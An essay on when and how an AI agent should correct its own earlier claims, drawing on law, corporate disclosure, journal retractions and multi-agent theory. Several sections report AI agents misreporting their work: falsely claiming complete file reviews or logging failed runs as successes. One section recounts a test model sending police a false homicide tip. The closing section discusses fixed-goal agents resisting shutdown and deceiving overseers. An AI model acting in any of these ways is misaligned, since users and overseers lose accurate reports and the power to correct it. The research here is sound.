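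American law treats the two cases similarly. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of case law that many US courts follow. Under section 551, a party to a business transaction who learns something that it knows will make one of its earlier statements untrue or misleading must take reasonable care to tell the other party before the transaction is complete. The same section covers a remark that the speaker never expected anyone to act on. If the speaker knows the remark is false and finds that the other party is about to rely on it in a deal between them, the speaker must say that it is false.

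In *Edwin Welsh v. William M. Mounger, II* (published by Justia), a Mississippi court cited an earlier case about a man who stayed silent about limits in covenants he had recorded himself, and repeated that he should have corrected the false impression before the deal closed. A Delaware judge recognised the same duty but found that it did not cover an internal analysis, because the analysis was not "subsequently acquired" information. This distinction could matter for the pump agent. If the newer datasheet was already in its search results that morning, the agent overlooked evidence rather than learned something new, but the user needs the warning just as much.

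The duty may begin before the speaker is sure that something has changed. One of the judges in the O'Flanagan case referred only to changes the speaker knew about, but Bigwood leans towards the wider standard American lawyers use, "reason to know". It includes cases where a fact is so likely that a prudent person would treat it as true until they could check, and so might withdraw the statement or warn the other side. A 9% chance that P doesn't fit would probably fall short of that standard, though in the earlier calculation flagging the claim was already worthwhile at 0.9%. The legal threshold should be higher because courts use it to decide when to penalise silence, whereas an agent is only deciding when to send the user a short message.

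These rules also stop applying once the deal is made, and by step 31 the agent has already placed the order. But the user is still relying on "P fits", because somebody still has to pay for the pumps and drill into the pipe. Bigwood cites an example that the legal scholar Page Keeton gave in 1936. A golfer plays a shot towards an empty green, and another player then steps out of a bunker into the ball's path. The golfer did nothing wrong by playing the shot, but must now shout a warning.

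### Correcting errors and updating forecasts

When a public company's statement turns out to be wrong, US securities law distinguishes between a *duty to correct* and a *duty to update*. According to *The Duty to Update*, a federal appeals court drew this distinction in 1995, in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine*. Inquirer Business' *Duty to correct vs duty to update* quotes the court's definitions. The duty to correct applies when a company makes a statement about the past that it believes is true but later discovers was false. It must then correct the statement "within a reasonable time". A duty to update would apply when later events make a forecast untrue.

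Courts broadly accept the duty to correct but disagree about the duty to update, which the *Stransky* court refused to recognise. According to Venable's *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information*, the main anti-fraud rule prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes a statement misleading in the circumstances in which the company made it. On a strict reading, a forecast that was honest and reasonable at the time does not break that rule if it later turns out to be wrong. Another appeals court was more willing to impose the duty in 1997. It let shareholders sue Quaker Oats, which had published a debt target and then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would take its debt well above the target.

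Under this division, the agent must correct "P fits", but whether it must update "we expect the pumps on Friday" is debatable. The argument against updating is weaker for the agent than for a company. A company that had to revise every forecast would be issuing notices to the whole market all year, whereas the agent made one forecast to one customer, who planned a day's work around it. Scanlon's principle of loss prevention would require the agent to warn the customer even if the forecast was reasonable.

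Companies have another reason to stay silent. The law firm Akin Gump observes in a practice note that company representatives may fear that a new disclosure will draw attention to the old mistake or weaken their position in negotiations. An AI agent could stay silent without fearing anything, if its training gave lower scores to replies that mention problems.

### When accounts and evidence turn out to be wrong

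For the most important corporate statements, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets a fixed deadline rather than requiring disclosure within a "reasonable" time. If a company concludes that nobody should rely on its published accounts because they contain an error, Item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K gives it four business days to say so in a public filing. The company must identify the affected accounts and briefly describe what it knows so far.

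The four days begin only when the board, one of its committees or an authorised officer reaches that conclusion, so a slow investigation of the problem delays the notice. For an agent, it would be safer to start counting from the first serious doubt.

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, has a standard that deals with this period of doubt. AS 2905 applies when an auditor learns, after signing a report, of facts that already existed at the time. The auditor must find out as soon as practicable whether the information is reliable. If it would have changed the report, and people still relying on the accounts would consider it important, the auditor asks the client to tell them. If a revision seems necessary but the right figures will take time to work out, the client should first announce that nobody should rely on the old accounts and that new ones will follow.

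If the client refuses, the auditor tells each member of the board, and then the regulators and anyone known to be relying on the report. Telling the regulator is often the only workable way to reach scattered investors. The pump agent's task is easier if it kept a list of who received each message.

Lawyers must correct certain false statements to a court and tell clients about some of their own mistakes. Under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer who knows that they made a false statement of material fact to a court must correct it. This duty lasts until the proceedings end, and it applies even when the correction reveals something the client wanted kept confidential. Under the association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018), a lawyer must promptly tell a current client about the lawyer's own error, such as a missed filing deadline, if it is reasonably likely to harm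 the client or would reasonably make the client consider hiring someone else. This duty does not extend to former clients.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With v O'Flanagan* | A statement that encouraged a contract stops being true | The other party | Before the contract | The speaker |
| Restatement, section 551 | New information makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading | The other party | Before the transaction is complete | The party who learns of it |
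| Securities: duty to correct | A statement about the past proves to have been false | Investors | A reasonable time | The company |
| Securities: duty to update (contested) | Later events make a forecast untrue | Investors | Unsettled | The company |
| Form 8-K, Item 4.02 | The company concludes that published accounts are unreliable because of an error | The public | Four business days | The board, a committee or an authorised officer |
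| AS 2905 | The auditor learns of earlier facts that would have changed the report | People relying on the accounts, or likely to | No fixed number of days | The client, or the auditor if the client refuses |
| Model Rule 3.3 | The lawyer learns that a material statement to the court was false | The court | Before the proceedings end | The lawyer |
| Formal Opinion 481 | The lawyer may have made a material error | The current client | Promptly | The lawyer |

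Opinion 481 lets the lawyer who made the mistake decide whether to disclose it, but judges that decision by what a disinterested lawyer would conclude. A disinterested standard seems sensible for agents too, because models treat a claim so differently when it appears to be their own. The harness could show a separate model the old claim, the new evidence and the list of people who relied on the claim, and ask whether a reasonable person on the list would want to be told.

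### Telling the other agents

Legal rules mostly concern parties with separate interests. Researchers who design teams of software agents ask instead what members with a shared goal owe one another. In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque extended their theory of persistent goals to groups. Suppose a team wants to bring about p, such as "the plant has forty working pumps". Their definition requires each member to be in one of two states:

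- The member doesn't yet believe p is true, and wants it to become true.
- The member believes that p is already true, can never be true, or no longer serves its purpose, and wants the whole team to mutually believe this.

*Mutual belief* means that every member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The joint goal lasts until the team mutually believes that p is true, impossible or pointless. So a member who privately discovers that p is impossible can't just stop work. It has to tell the others, because otherwise they will keep working towards p and counting on its help.

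This definition doesn't quite cover the pump case. When the first agent learns that P doesn't fit, the plan has failed, but the joint goal is neither met nor impossible, because the plant can still get forty working pumps. The computer scientist Nicholas Jennings dealt with this in the 1990s by adding *conventions*, rules that specify when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must then tell the others. His model of joint responsibility, which he tested in software for managing an electricity network, also requires a member to tell the team when the agreed plan will no longer produce the result, or when someone can't carry out a step or has failed to. The first agent would then have to tell the second as soon as it learned that buying P would not lead to working pumps.

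Both accounts start from what a member believes, so a 9% doubt would not trigger a message under either. A team would need an extra convention for flags, such as requiring an agent to report a doubt to any other agent about to take a costly step that depends on the claim. An unreliable network also cannot guarantee mutual belief. If messages can get lost, the sender needs a confirmation, the receiver needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on without end. In practice, one reply is usually enough if it has some content, such as "I have paused pipework steps 4 to 9", which shows more than "Received" does.

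### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

When an agent gives a customer false information and nobody corrects it, courts have so far held the firm responsible. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a web page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

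Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

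Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. He thought customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Similarly, posting the newer datasheet on the firm's website would be a poor way to correct "P fits" for someone who had already read the agent's message. When Moffatt complained, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline would update the chatbot. That would help later customers but not Moffatt, who had already paid.

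The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the amount was small. The German judgment of May 2026 came from a higher court, but it concerned an order to stop making false statements, not compensation for somebody who had relied on one. In neither case had the chatbot discovered its own mistake and stayed silent. If a firm is liable for what its agent says, it has a strong reason to have the agent report such mistakes and to give somebody the authority to correct them.

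### What developers ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to be forthright with the user about their knowledge, confidence and actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. It also requires a model that acts against the instructions of those with authority over it to stop at once and alert a human. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an update in August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and mention no change to the rule on being forthright.

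The model's duty to speak up is to the user. Models should not mislead third parties, but the document does not ask them to volunteer warnings to third parties. OpenAI also bars models from whistleblowing on their own initiative, and from contacting people to solve a user's problem unless instructed to. An auditor whose client refuses to act can go to the regulator, but a pump agent that follows this document would have to make its case to the user. It could still refuse to tell the customer that Friday was certain, unless somebody with authority had explicitly instructed it to.

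It is hard to tell how well models follow this rule in practice. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the prompts were short text conversations, and the tests did not yet cover agents at work. A model can be honest about what it knows in a chat and still give a misleading account of a long task.

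### What agents report about their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's context window. The researchers used the log of tool calls to check which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

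Even by that lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. They disclosed the gap in only 152 of these runs, explicitly claimed a complete review in 409, and said nothing about the gap in 213. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have finished about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

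These reports hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew that someone still had to check the files.

Using more agents did not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate work to sub-agents, the models opened more files. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying these rates to all agent work.

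Advani, whose customer-service results appeared earlier, also examined coding agents that operated simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The agents recorded in a database whether they had succeeded. Of the failed runs with such a record, the agents had marked 76% as successes. They used old models, such as GPT-4o. The figure covers only two of the four agent designs; the other two always recorded success when they finished.

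A second model that reads the transcript is not a reliable safeguard either. Advani had five models judge the customer-service runs, and they tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the job was done. When each method was limited to flagging 10% of the runs, the best judge caught 13% of the false reports, while a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples caught 72%. Checking the database directly would be better still where the firm has access to it.

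### Training models to confess

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, describes an attempt to train models to report their own lapses. After giving its normal answer, the model writes a separate confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them and mentions any doubts. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers its reward for the main answer. The model therefore gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its confession, even if the shortcut earned the main answer a higher reward.

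The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task or ignoring instructions. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The other 95.6% includes cases where it didn't misbehave, so it isn't the share of lapses the model admitted. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest, because the model often confessed honestly before training. Confessing doesn't prevent the misconduct, and a model can't confess to an error it is unaware of.

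An earlier effort gives some reason for caution. Smyth and colleagues recall that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. They might have admitted the gaps in a separate confession, but the study did not ask for one.

A confession would also need two changes to help the pump agent's user. It covers the answer the model has just given, but "P fits" was an honest statement that came into doubt thirty steps later, so the harness would have to prompt the model about old claims as well as its latest reply. Somebody would also have to pass the answer on, because if only the developer reads it, a fitter could still drill.

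### Deciding what is material

US securities law has a well-developed test for which facts a company must disclose. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. For uncertain events, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A small chance of a very large loss can therefore be material.

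The same fact can be material to one person and not to another. At a 9% chance that P doesn't fit, the user faces an expected loss of $540 from standing by the claim, and a flag takes up $50 worth of time. The customer is in a different position. Suppose a delay would waste $2,000 on an idle crane, and a warning would cost the customer $300 in rearranged work, whether or not the delay happens. If p is now the chance that the delivery slips, L the loss a warning would prevent and c the cost of the warning, the agent should warn the customer when:

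pL > c

The agent should tell the customer only if p is above 15%. If the delivery slips only when P doesn't fit, a 9% chance that it doesn't fit is worth mentioning to the user but not yet to the customer. Once the agent knows that replacements will probably come on Monday, it needs to tell the customer too.

L also depends on when the warning arrives. If the customer can cancel the crane for free until noon on Wednesday, a warning on Tuesday could save the whole $2,000, and one on Thursday might save nothing. The agent should therefore warn each recipient in time for their next decision, much as the buyer of the medical practice needed the truth before he signed. If the user will reply on Tuesday, the agent can wait for that reply at no cost to the customer.

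| What the agent finds | User | Second agent | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelt product name in the order confirmation | Log only | No message | No message |
| A slightly cheaper pump, after the order | Next summary | No message | No message |
| A 9% chance that P doesn't fit | Tell now | Tell now, and hold the drilling | Wait for the user's reply, if it will come before noon on Wednesday |
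| P doesn't fit, and replacements will arrive on Monday | Tell now | Tell now | Tell now, if the agent has authority to |

The numbers are guesses about somebody else's business, and the agent may not even know there is a crane. When it can't estimate the loss, it can ask the user what the customer has planned. A promise should also lower the threshold for telling the customer. If the customer had asked whether they could count on Friday and the agent had said yes, they would have good reason to expect to be told about a 9% doubt.

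### The risk of too many warnings

A common objection to strict disclosure rules is that they hide important facts among trivial ones. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court gave this as a reason not to set the standard of materiality too low, warning that fear of liability might lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". OpenAI similarly points out that users may get into the habit of approving everything if agents ask them to confirm trivial actions.

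Automatic monitoring has the same problem. When Advani's classifier flagged 10% of runs, half the flags were false alarms. In 1,000 runs, a reviewer would receive 100 alerts, of which 50 would correctly identify false reports, and the classifier would miss about 20 more. That may be a fair use of a reviewer's time, but few users would put up with that rate of false alarms from an agent that messages them all day.

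The objection is a good argument against alerting the user to every correction, but not against recording them all. OpenAI's rule is that a model with a lot to disclose should put the key points first and offer a detailed record on request. The pump agent could keep every correction in a log, collect minor ones in a daily summary, and interrupt the user only for material ones. It could also combine related alerts, putting the doubtful flange, the order and the delivery date in one message with the deadline at the top.

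The agent must still judge what is material, and the agents in Smyth's study were bad at judging what to disclose about their own work. The SEC's Form 8-K suggests a partial solution, because companies must report some of the events it lists without first deciding whether they are material. An operator could set similar rules in the harness. For example, the harness could automatically notify the user whenever the agent withdraws or doubts a claim that supports an order above $500, or a date it has given a customer. A few notices would be unnecessary, but the agent could not leave out the one about the pumps.

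## How correction notices are written and whether they work

Once the agent decides to tell the user that "P fits" was wrong, it has to write the correction. Scientific journals and newspapers have long experience writing corrections, because they can't recall published copies or identify most of their readers. Their notices follow fairly settled rules, but many readers never see the notices, and some who do still use the withdrawn information.

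### Three kinds of notice

Many journals follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to alert readers to articles so flawed that their findings are unreliable, whether through honest error or misconduct. The 2019 version listed the main grounds for retraction: clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, plagiarism, duplicate publication, use of data without permission, unethical research, manipulated peer review and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. The 2025 version also tells journals to retract work when they can't verify who wrote it or who is accountable for it, according to Library Learning Space's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* (2025).

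If only a small part of a reliable article is wrong, the editor publishes a correction. COPE recommends an *expression of concern* when the concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but the editor doesn't yet have the information to choose between a correction and a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE also recommends one when an investigation will take several months.

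| Journal notice | When the editor publishes it | What an agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small part of a reliable article is wrong | Revise |
| Expression of concern | The doubt is credible but unresolved | Flag |
| Retraction | Nobody can rely on the findings | Retract |

When a journal or an AI agent retracts a claim, it isn't asserting the opposite, so retracting a trial in which a drug worked doesn't show that the drug fails.

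Under COPE's 2019 guidelines, a retraction notice should identify the article and link to it, name who is retracting it, give the reasons, and keep to the facts in neutral language. Editors should publish it promptly and make it free to read. COPE sets no deadline for deciding whether to retract, because investigations vary so much in length, so an expression of concern is the only early warning readers get.

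The Washington Post's *Policies and Standards* uses slightly different categories. The paper publishes a correction when it makes a substantive change to an article, a clarification when the facts were right but the wording was unclear, and an editor's note when an error calls the whole article into question. If it sends a mistaken alert to readers' phones, it sends another with the accurate information. It corrects social media posts on the platform where they appeared, and it generally turns down requests to take articles offline. The table has no equivalent of the clarification, but an agent would often need one, for example when "P fits the flange" was true but the user took it to mean that P would work.

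Journals and newspapers both keep the article available, mark it and explain what was wrong. A journal leaves the text of a retracted article as it was, while a newspaper usually fixes the sentence online and describes the old wording in a note. The journals' method looks safer for an agent's own history, since the models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested did worse after someone had edited a mistake out of the record.

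### Marking every copy

A notice on a journal's website doesn't reach someone who opens a PDF they saved last year. Databases, libraries and reference managers also keep their own metadata for each article, such as its title, authors and identifier. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024), a set of voluntary recommendations from a US standards body, covers how to get news of a retraction into all of these copies.

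The publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of a retracted article's title, in the article and in its metadata. The colon distinguishes the label from a title that begins with the same word, as a dental paper called "Retracted Teeth" could. The publisher also adds a watermark to the PDF and prints the date of retraction at the top of its pages. The article and the notice link to each other, and any "cite this article" button includes the word in the citation. The publisher then sends the new status in machine-readable form to the databases and archives that received the original.

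Where feasible, the publisher should also tell those responsible for work that relied heavily on the article, such as a meta-analysis that used its data. They then decide for themselves what to do. The pump agent is in a similar position with the second agent, which has to work out which of its own pipework steps to drop.

The reason for a retraction is passed on less reliably than the retraction itself. NISO lists the reason as recommended rather than essential metadata, and publishers usually write it as free text. Sometimes the law prevents them from giving it. NISO warns that people and machines may take a missing tag for a problem to mean that the problem doesn't exist.

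The mark goes in the title because that is the part other systems copy. The equivalent in an agent's memory is the sentence that a search retrieves. If the pump agent leaves "P fits" unchanged and writes the retraction in a separate entry, a later search may return the old claim first, as LightMem's searches usually did. The agent should change the entry to "RETRACTED: P fits" and add a pointer to the explanation.

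When publishers issue an expression of concern, they don't generally change the paper's title or watermark the PDF. A human reader may still see the link to the notice, but the memory products Kwon tested turned doubtful remarks into plain facts. An agent that flags a claim should therefore put the doubt in the entry itself, rather than only in a linked notice.

Publishers sometimes have to remove the original, for example because a court orders it or the text endangers someone's health or privacy. NISO treats such removals as rare, and asks publishers to keep the title, authors and other metadata and to explain the removal. An agent that had stored a customer's medical details by mistake could similarly delete them and leave a dated note that it had removed something.

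### Citations that don't mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Citing authors also described the papers in much the same way before and after retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, gives a similar figure, roughly 5%, for such studies in general.

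Some of those authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared, and others may have known about it but not thought it worth mentioning. These reasons can't explain every omission. Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a falsified clinical trial of omega-3 fatty acids for eleven years after its retraction in 2008. Of the 112 later citations they could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction, and 44 of those described the trial in some detail.

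Retraction marks often did not reach readers. When Bakker and colleagues (2024) looked up retracted public health papers in eleven databases and other sources, fewer than half of the records showed the retraction, and fewer than 5% of the papers were marked everywhere they were listed. These studies mostly cover years before NISO's recommendations, so they are better evidence that the recommendations were needed than that they fail.

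### Why people go on using what they know is wrong

Even a reader who has understood a correction may keep relying on the original claim. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, after Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, in which participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this by stating that the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards why the fire had been so intense, people still mentioned the paint and gas, including people who could recall the correction.

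An immediate correction worked no better than a later one, which suggests that the problem was not that participants had built too many conclusions on the claim before it was corrected. They mentioned the paint and gas much less when the messages also reported evidence of arson. This gave them another explanation for the fire, whereas simply withdrawing the original claim left them without one.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 such studies, with more than 6,500 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections removed most of the false information's effect, leaving a small one. They worked better when they gave a coherent account or came from the source of the error. They worked less well if people had met the claim several times, or a long time had passed, before the correction. The finding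 on delay disagrees with Johnson and Seifert, whose participants read the whole story in one sitting.

It is less clear that adding detail to a correction helps. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), Chan and colleagues found that detailed corrections were associated with a larger change of mind but also with more persistence of the false belief. The belief was also more persistent in people who had thought up their own reasons for it. A user who has already explained to a colleague why P is the right pump may therefore need more than a one-line retraction.

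In *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) tested whether quoting an error reinforces it, as writers sometimes worry it will. Corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it, since the reader has to know which belief to give up.

Most of these experiments used invented news stories, and their participants had no money at stake. A user who could lose $4,800 might read a correction more carefully, or might resist it because they have already paid for the pumps.

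Language models don't reliably share this human weakness, and those that Park and colleagues tested often dropped conclusions that still had other support. A correction written for a model therefore needs to list what hasn't changed, as well as provide the replacement for the old claim that human readers mainly need.

### Whether models notice that a paper was retracted

A model can only take a retraction into account if it has information about it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) took 217 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted or that had raised similar concerns, and asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and the model gave 190 of the articles fairly high scores. The researchers then took 61 claims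 from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were yes or leaned that way.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and it was asked to judge quality rather than look for a retraction. Tools built for research should do better, because they search the literature. In 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four of them with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. None of the tools noted that the papers they cited had been retracted. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and it cited only five of the papers when the magazine repeated the test two months later.

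That improvement came from better data rather than more careful reasoning by the model. Newer models are much stronger than those of 2025, but even a careful reader still can't tell from an unmarked copy that the document was retracted. The pump agent has the same problem with D1 if it finds the sheet on the website of a distributor that never took it down. Before any large order, its harness could look up the part number on the manufacturer's site rather than rely on the agent to become suspicious.

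### A rule for messages between agents

Written rules for agents that correct one another are still rare. One comes from gptme, an open-source agent project. gptme's *Proactive Correction in Agent Messages* tells an agent that has sent bad advice to another agent to correct it at once, before the other acts on it, and in the same channel. If the advice was a comment on a task in a shared tracker, the correction goes under the same task. The agent should:

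1. quote the wrong advice, word for word if it is short
2. withdraw it explicitly, with one sentence on what was wrong
3. give the right advice
4. confirm which parts of the original message still apply

The last step is unusual. Under the rule, an agent should avoid messages such as "ignore my last message", because the other agent can't tell how much to discard. If step 3 of five was wrong, the sender should send a corrected step 3 and confirm the other four. Confirming the correct steps may help a model that would otherwise discard too much, although similar reminders made little difference in Park and colleagues' tests.

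The project wrote the rule down on 6 March 2026, after two corrections in a single session. An agent that coordinated others had recommended a small, cheap model as a fallback for a monitoring agent, then realised that small models are unreliable when a task needs several tool calls. The same agent had also sent settings with some required fields missing, which its principal noticed before the receiving agent used them. These cases show how the rule came about, but they don't show whether it works better than a shorter message.

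The rule also applies only when the sender already knows the right answer, so it doesn't cover a claim that is merely in doubt, as in the pump agent's case at step 31. It doesn't require a reply either, so the sender may not learn whether the other agent has changed its plan.

### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. As part of an automated test, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message from Anthropic's report. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact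 fields empty. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September. Police said the company told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Using the earlier date, the tip went uncorrected for 81 days, including nine after Anthropic discovered it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

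Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company notified each agency involved. The police then searched their records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to their statement reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They also met with the company. The published statements describe no follow-up through the form and no note on the stored tip, so the withdrawal, as far as either side has described it, consisted of the company telling the department.

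That was probably the right channel. Under gptme's rule, the correction would have gone through the tip form and might have ended up in spam too. To correct a message in an official record, the sender needs to reach someone who is responsible for the record and can find the entry. The exact submission time, 11:27 p.m., would help that person find it. The tip carried no name or address, so the police couldn't have asked the sender anything, and the correction had to come from Anthropic.

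The nine-day delay is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote that it informed the department as soon as its technical review was complete. An editor in that position could have published an expression of concern. Similarly, the company could have told the department on 28 September that one of its models appeared to have submitted the tip, and asked it not to act on the tip during the review. The delay did little damage, but only because a spam filter had stopped the tip in July.

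### A notice for the pump order

Suppose the manufacturer has now confirmed that it changed the flange after publishing D1, so the agent can revise its claim and not just retract it. It is Tuesday afternoon. The agent could write to the user:

> I retract my 9:40 message from this morning, which said "Pump P fits your system." P does not fit without an adapter. I relied on datasheet D1, which lists a 50 mm flange, but the manufacturer confirmed today that D1 is out of date and that P now has a 65 mm flange. This is urgent because 40 units of P ($4,800) are on order, and the supplier charges $1,200 for cancellations after midnight. I have asked it to cancel, but it has not confirmed. If you would rather keep P and buy adapters, could you tell me now? Could you also make sure no one drills for P? The planning agent has paused pipework steps 4 to 9. It is still correct that P works with your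 controller (test sheet D3). Pump Q is a possible replacement. It has a 50 mm flange on the manufacturer's current datasheet, but I have not yet checked it against your controller. The customer still expects delivery on Friday and can cancel the crane free of charge until noon tomorrow. May I tell them that the date is in doubt?

The notice quotes the old claim so that the user knows which belief to drop, and explains why D1 was misleading so that the change makes sense. It offers Q as a replacement but states what the agent hasn't checked, because claiming that Q fits without testing it would repeat the original mistake. A user who reads only the first three paragraphs will still see the deadline.

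The second agent needs less information. Its memory entry could read: "RETRACTED: P fits. P has a 65 mm flange and needs an adapter. The controller claim stands (D3). Do not plan pipework for P until the user chooses between P with adapters and Q." The customer needs only the doubtful date, the new date if there is one, and a reminder about the crane.

If the manufacturer hadn't yet replied, the first line to the user would be "IN DOUBT: 'Pump P fits your system'", and the agent would add when it expects an answer. NISO asks editors who don't intend to follow up on an expression of concern to make that clear in the notice. An agent that doesn't intend to follow up should also say so, because a user who sees "in doubt" will otherwise assume that somebody is still checking.

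## Commitments and the human power to correct the agent

Suppose the user replies to the notice, chooses pump Q and lets the agent write to the customer. On Wednesday morning the customer asks, "Can I count on Monday?" With the user's approval, the agent says yes, and the customer books the crane for Monday at a cost of $2,000. The agent then buys forty Q pumps. On Thursday, before they ship, the user writes, "Stop all work on this order." The agent has made a promise to the customer, but the user, who has authority over the agent, has told it to stop.

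### Why a fixed goal is a reason to resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, so any new agents it creates have to be corrigible too.

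An agent that maximises a fixed goal has reason to violate all of these. If its only goal is to get forty pumps to the customer on Monday, it gives stopping a low score because stopping makes success less likely. It also gives a low score to any change to its goal. Learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal makes no difference, because it judges that information by the goal it already has.

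Adding a penalty for deception doesn't remove the reason to deceive. The agent would look for ways to influence people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to fix a toaster that burns bread.

They also tried to give the agent one goal for normal operation and another, shutting down, for when the user presses a button. It is hard to decide how much to reward the shutdown. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 points to the agent, there is a 10% chance that the user will press the button, and misleading the user loses the agent 1 point. If shutting down earns 60 points, an honest agent expects 96 points (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60), while an agent that misleads the user into never pressing the button gets 99. If shutting down earns 140 points, the agent does best by provoking the user into pressing it.

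*Utility indifference*, a method from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The agent then has no incentive to change the chance of a shutdown, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command. It can also gain by having the button pressed after bad news, because it plans as if only the cases without a press counted. The paper concludes that no known proposal met all its requirements.

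Developers don't write a single fixed goal into a language model, so this argument doesn't show that the pump agent will resist the user. But a promise can have a similar effect within one task. An agent that treats "deliver on Monday" as something it must achieve no matter what has a reason to interpret the stop order narrowly, or to ship the pumps before reading it. Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment avoids this, because the agent may drop the goal once it believes the user has cancelled it.

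### When it pays to let a person decide

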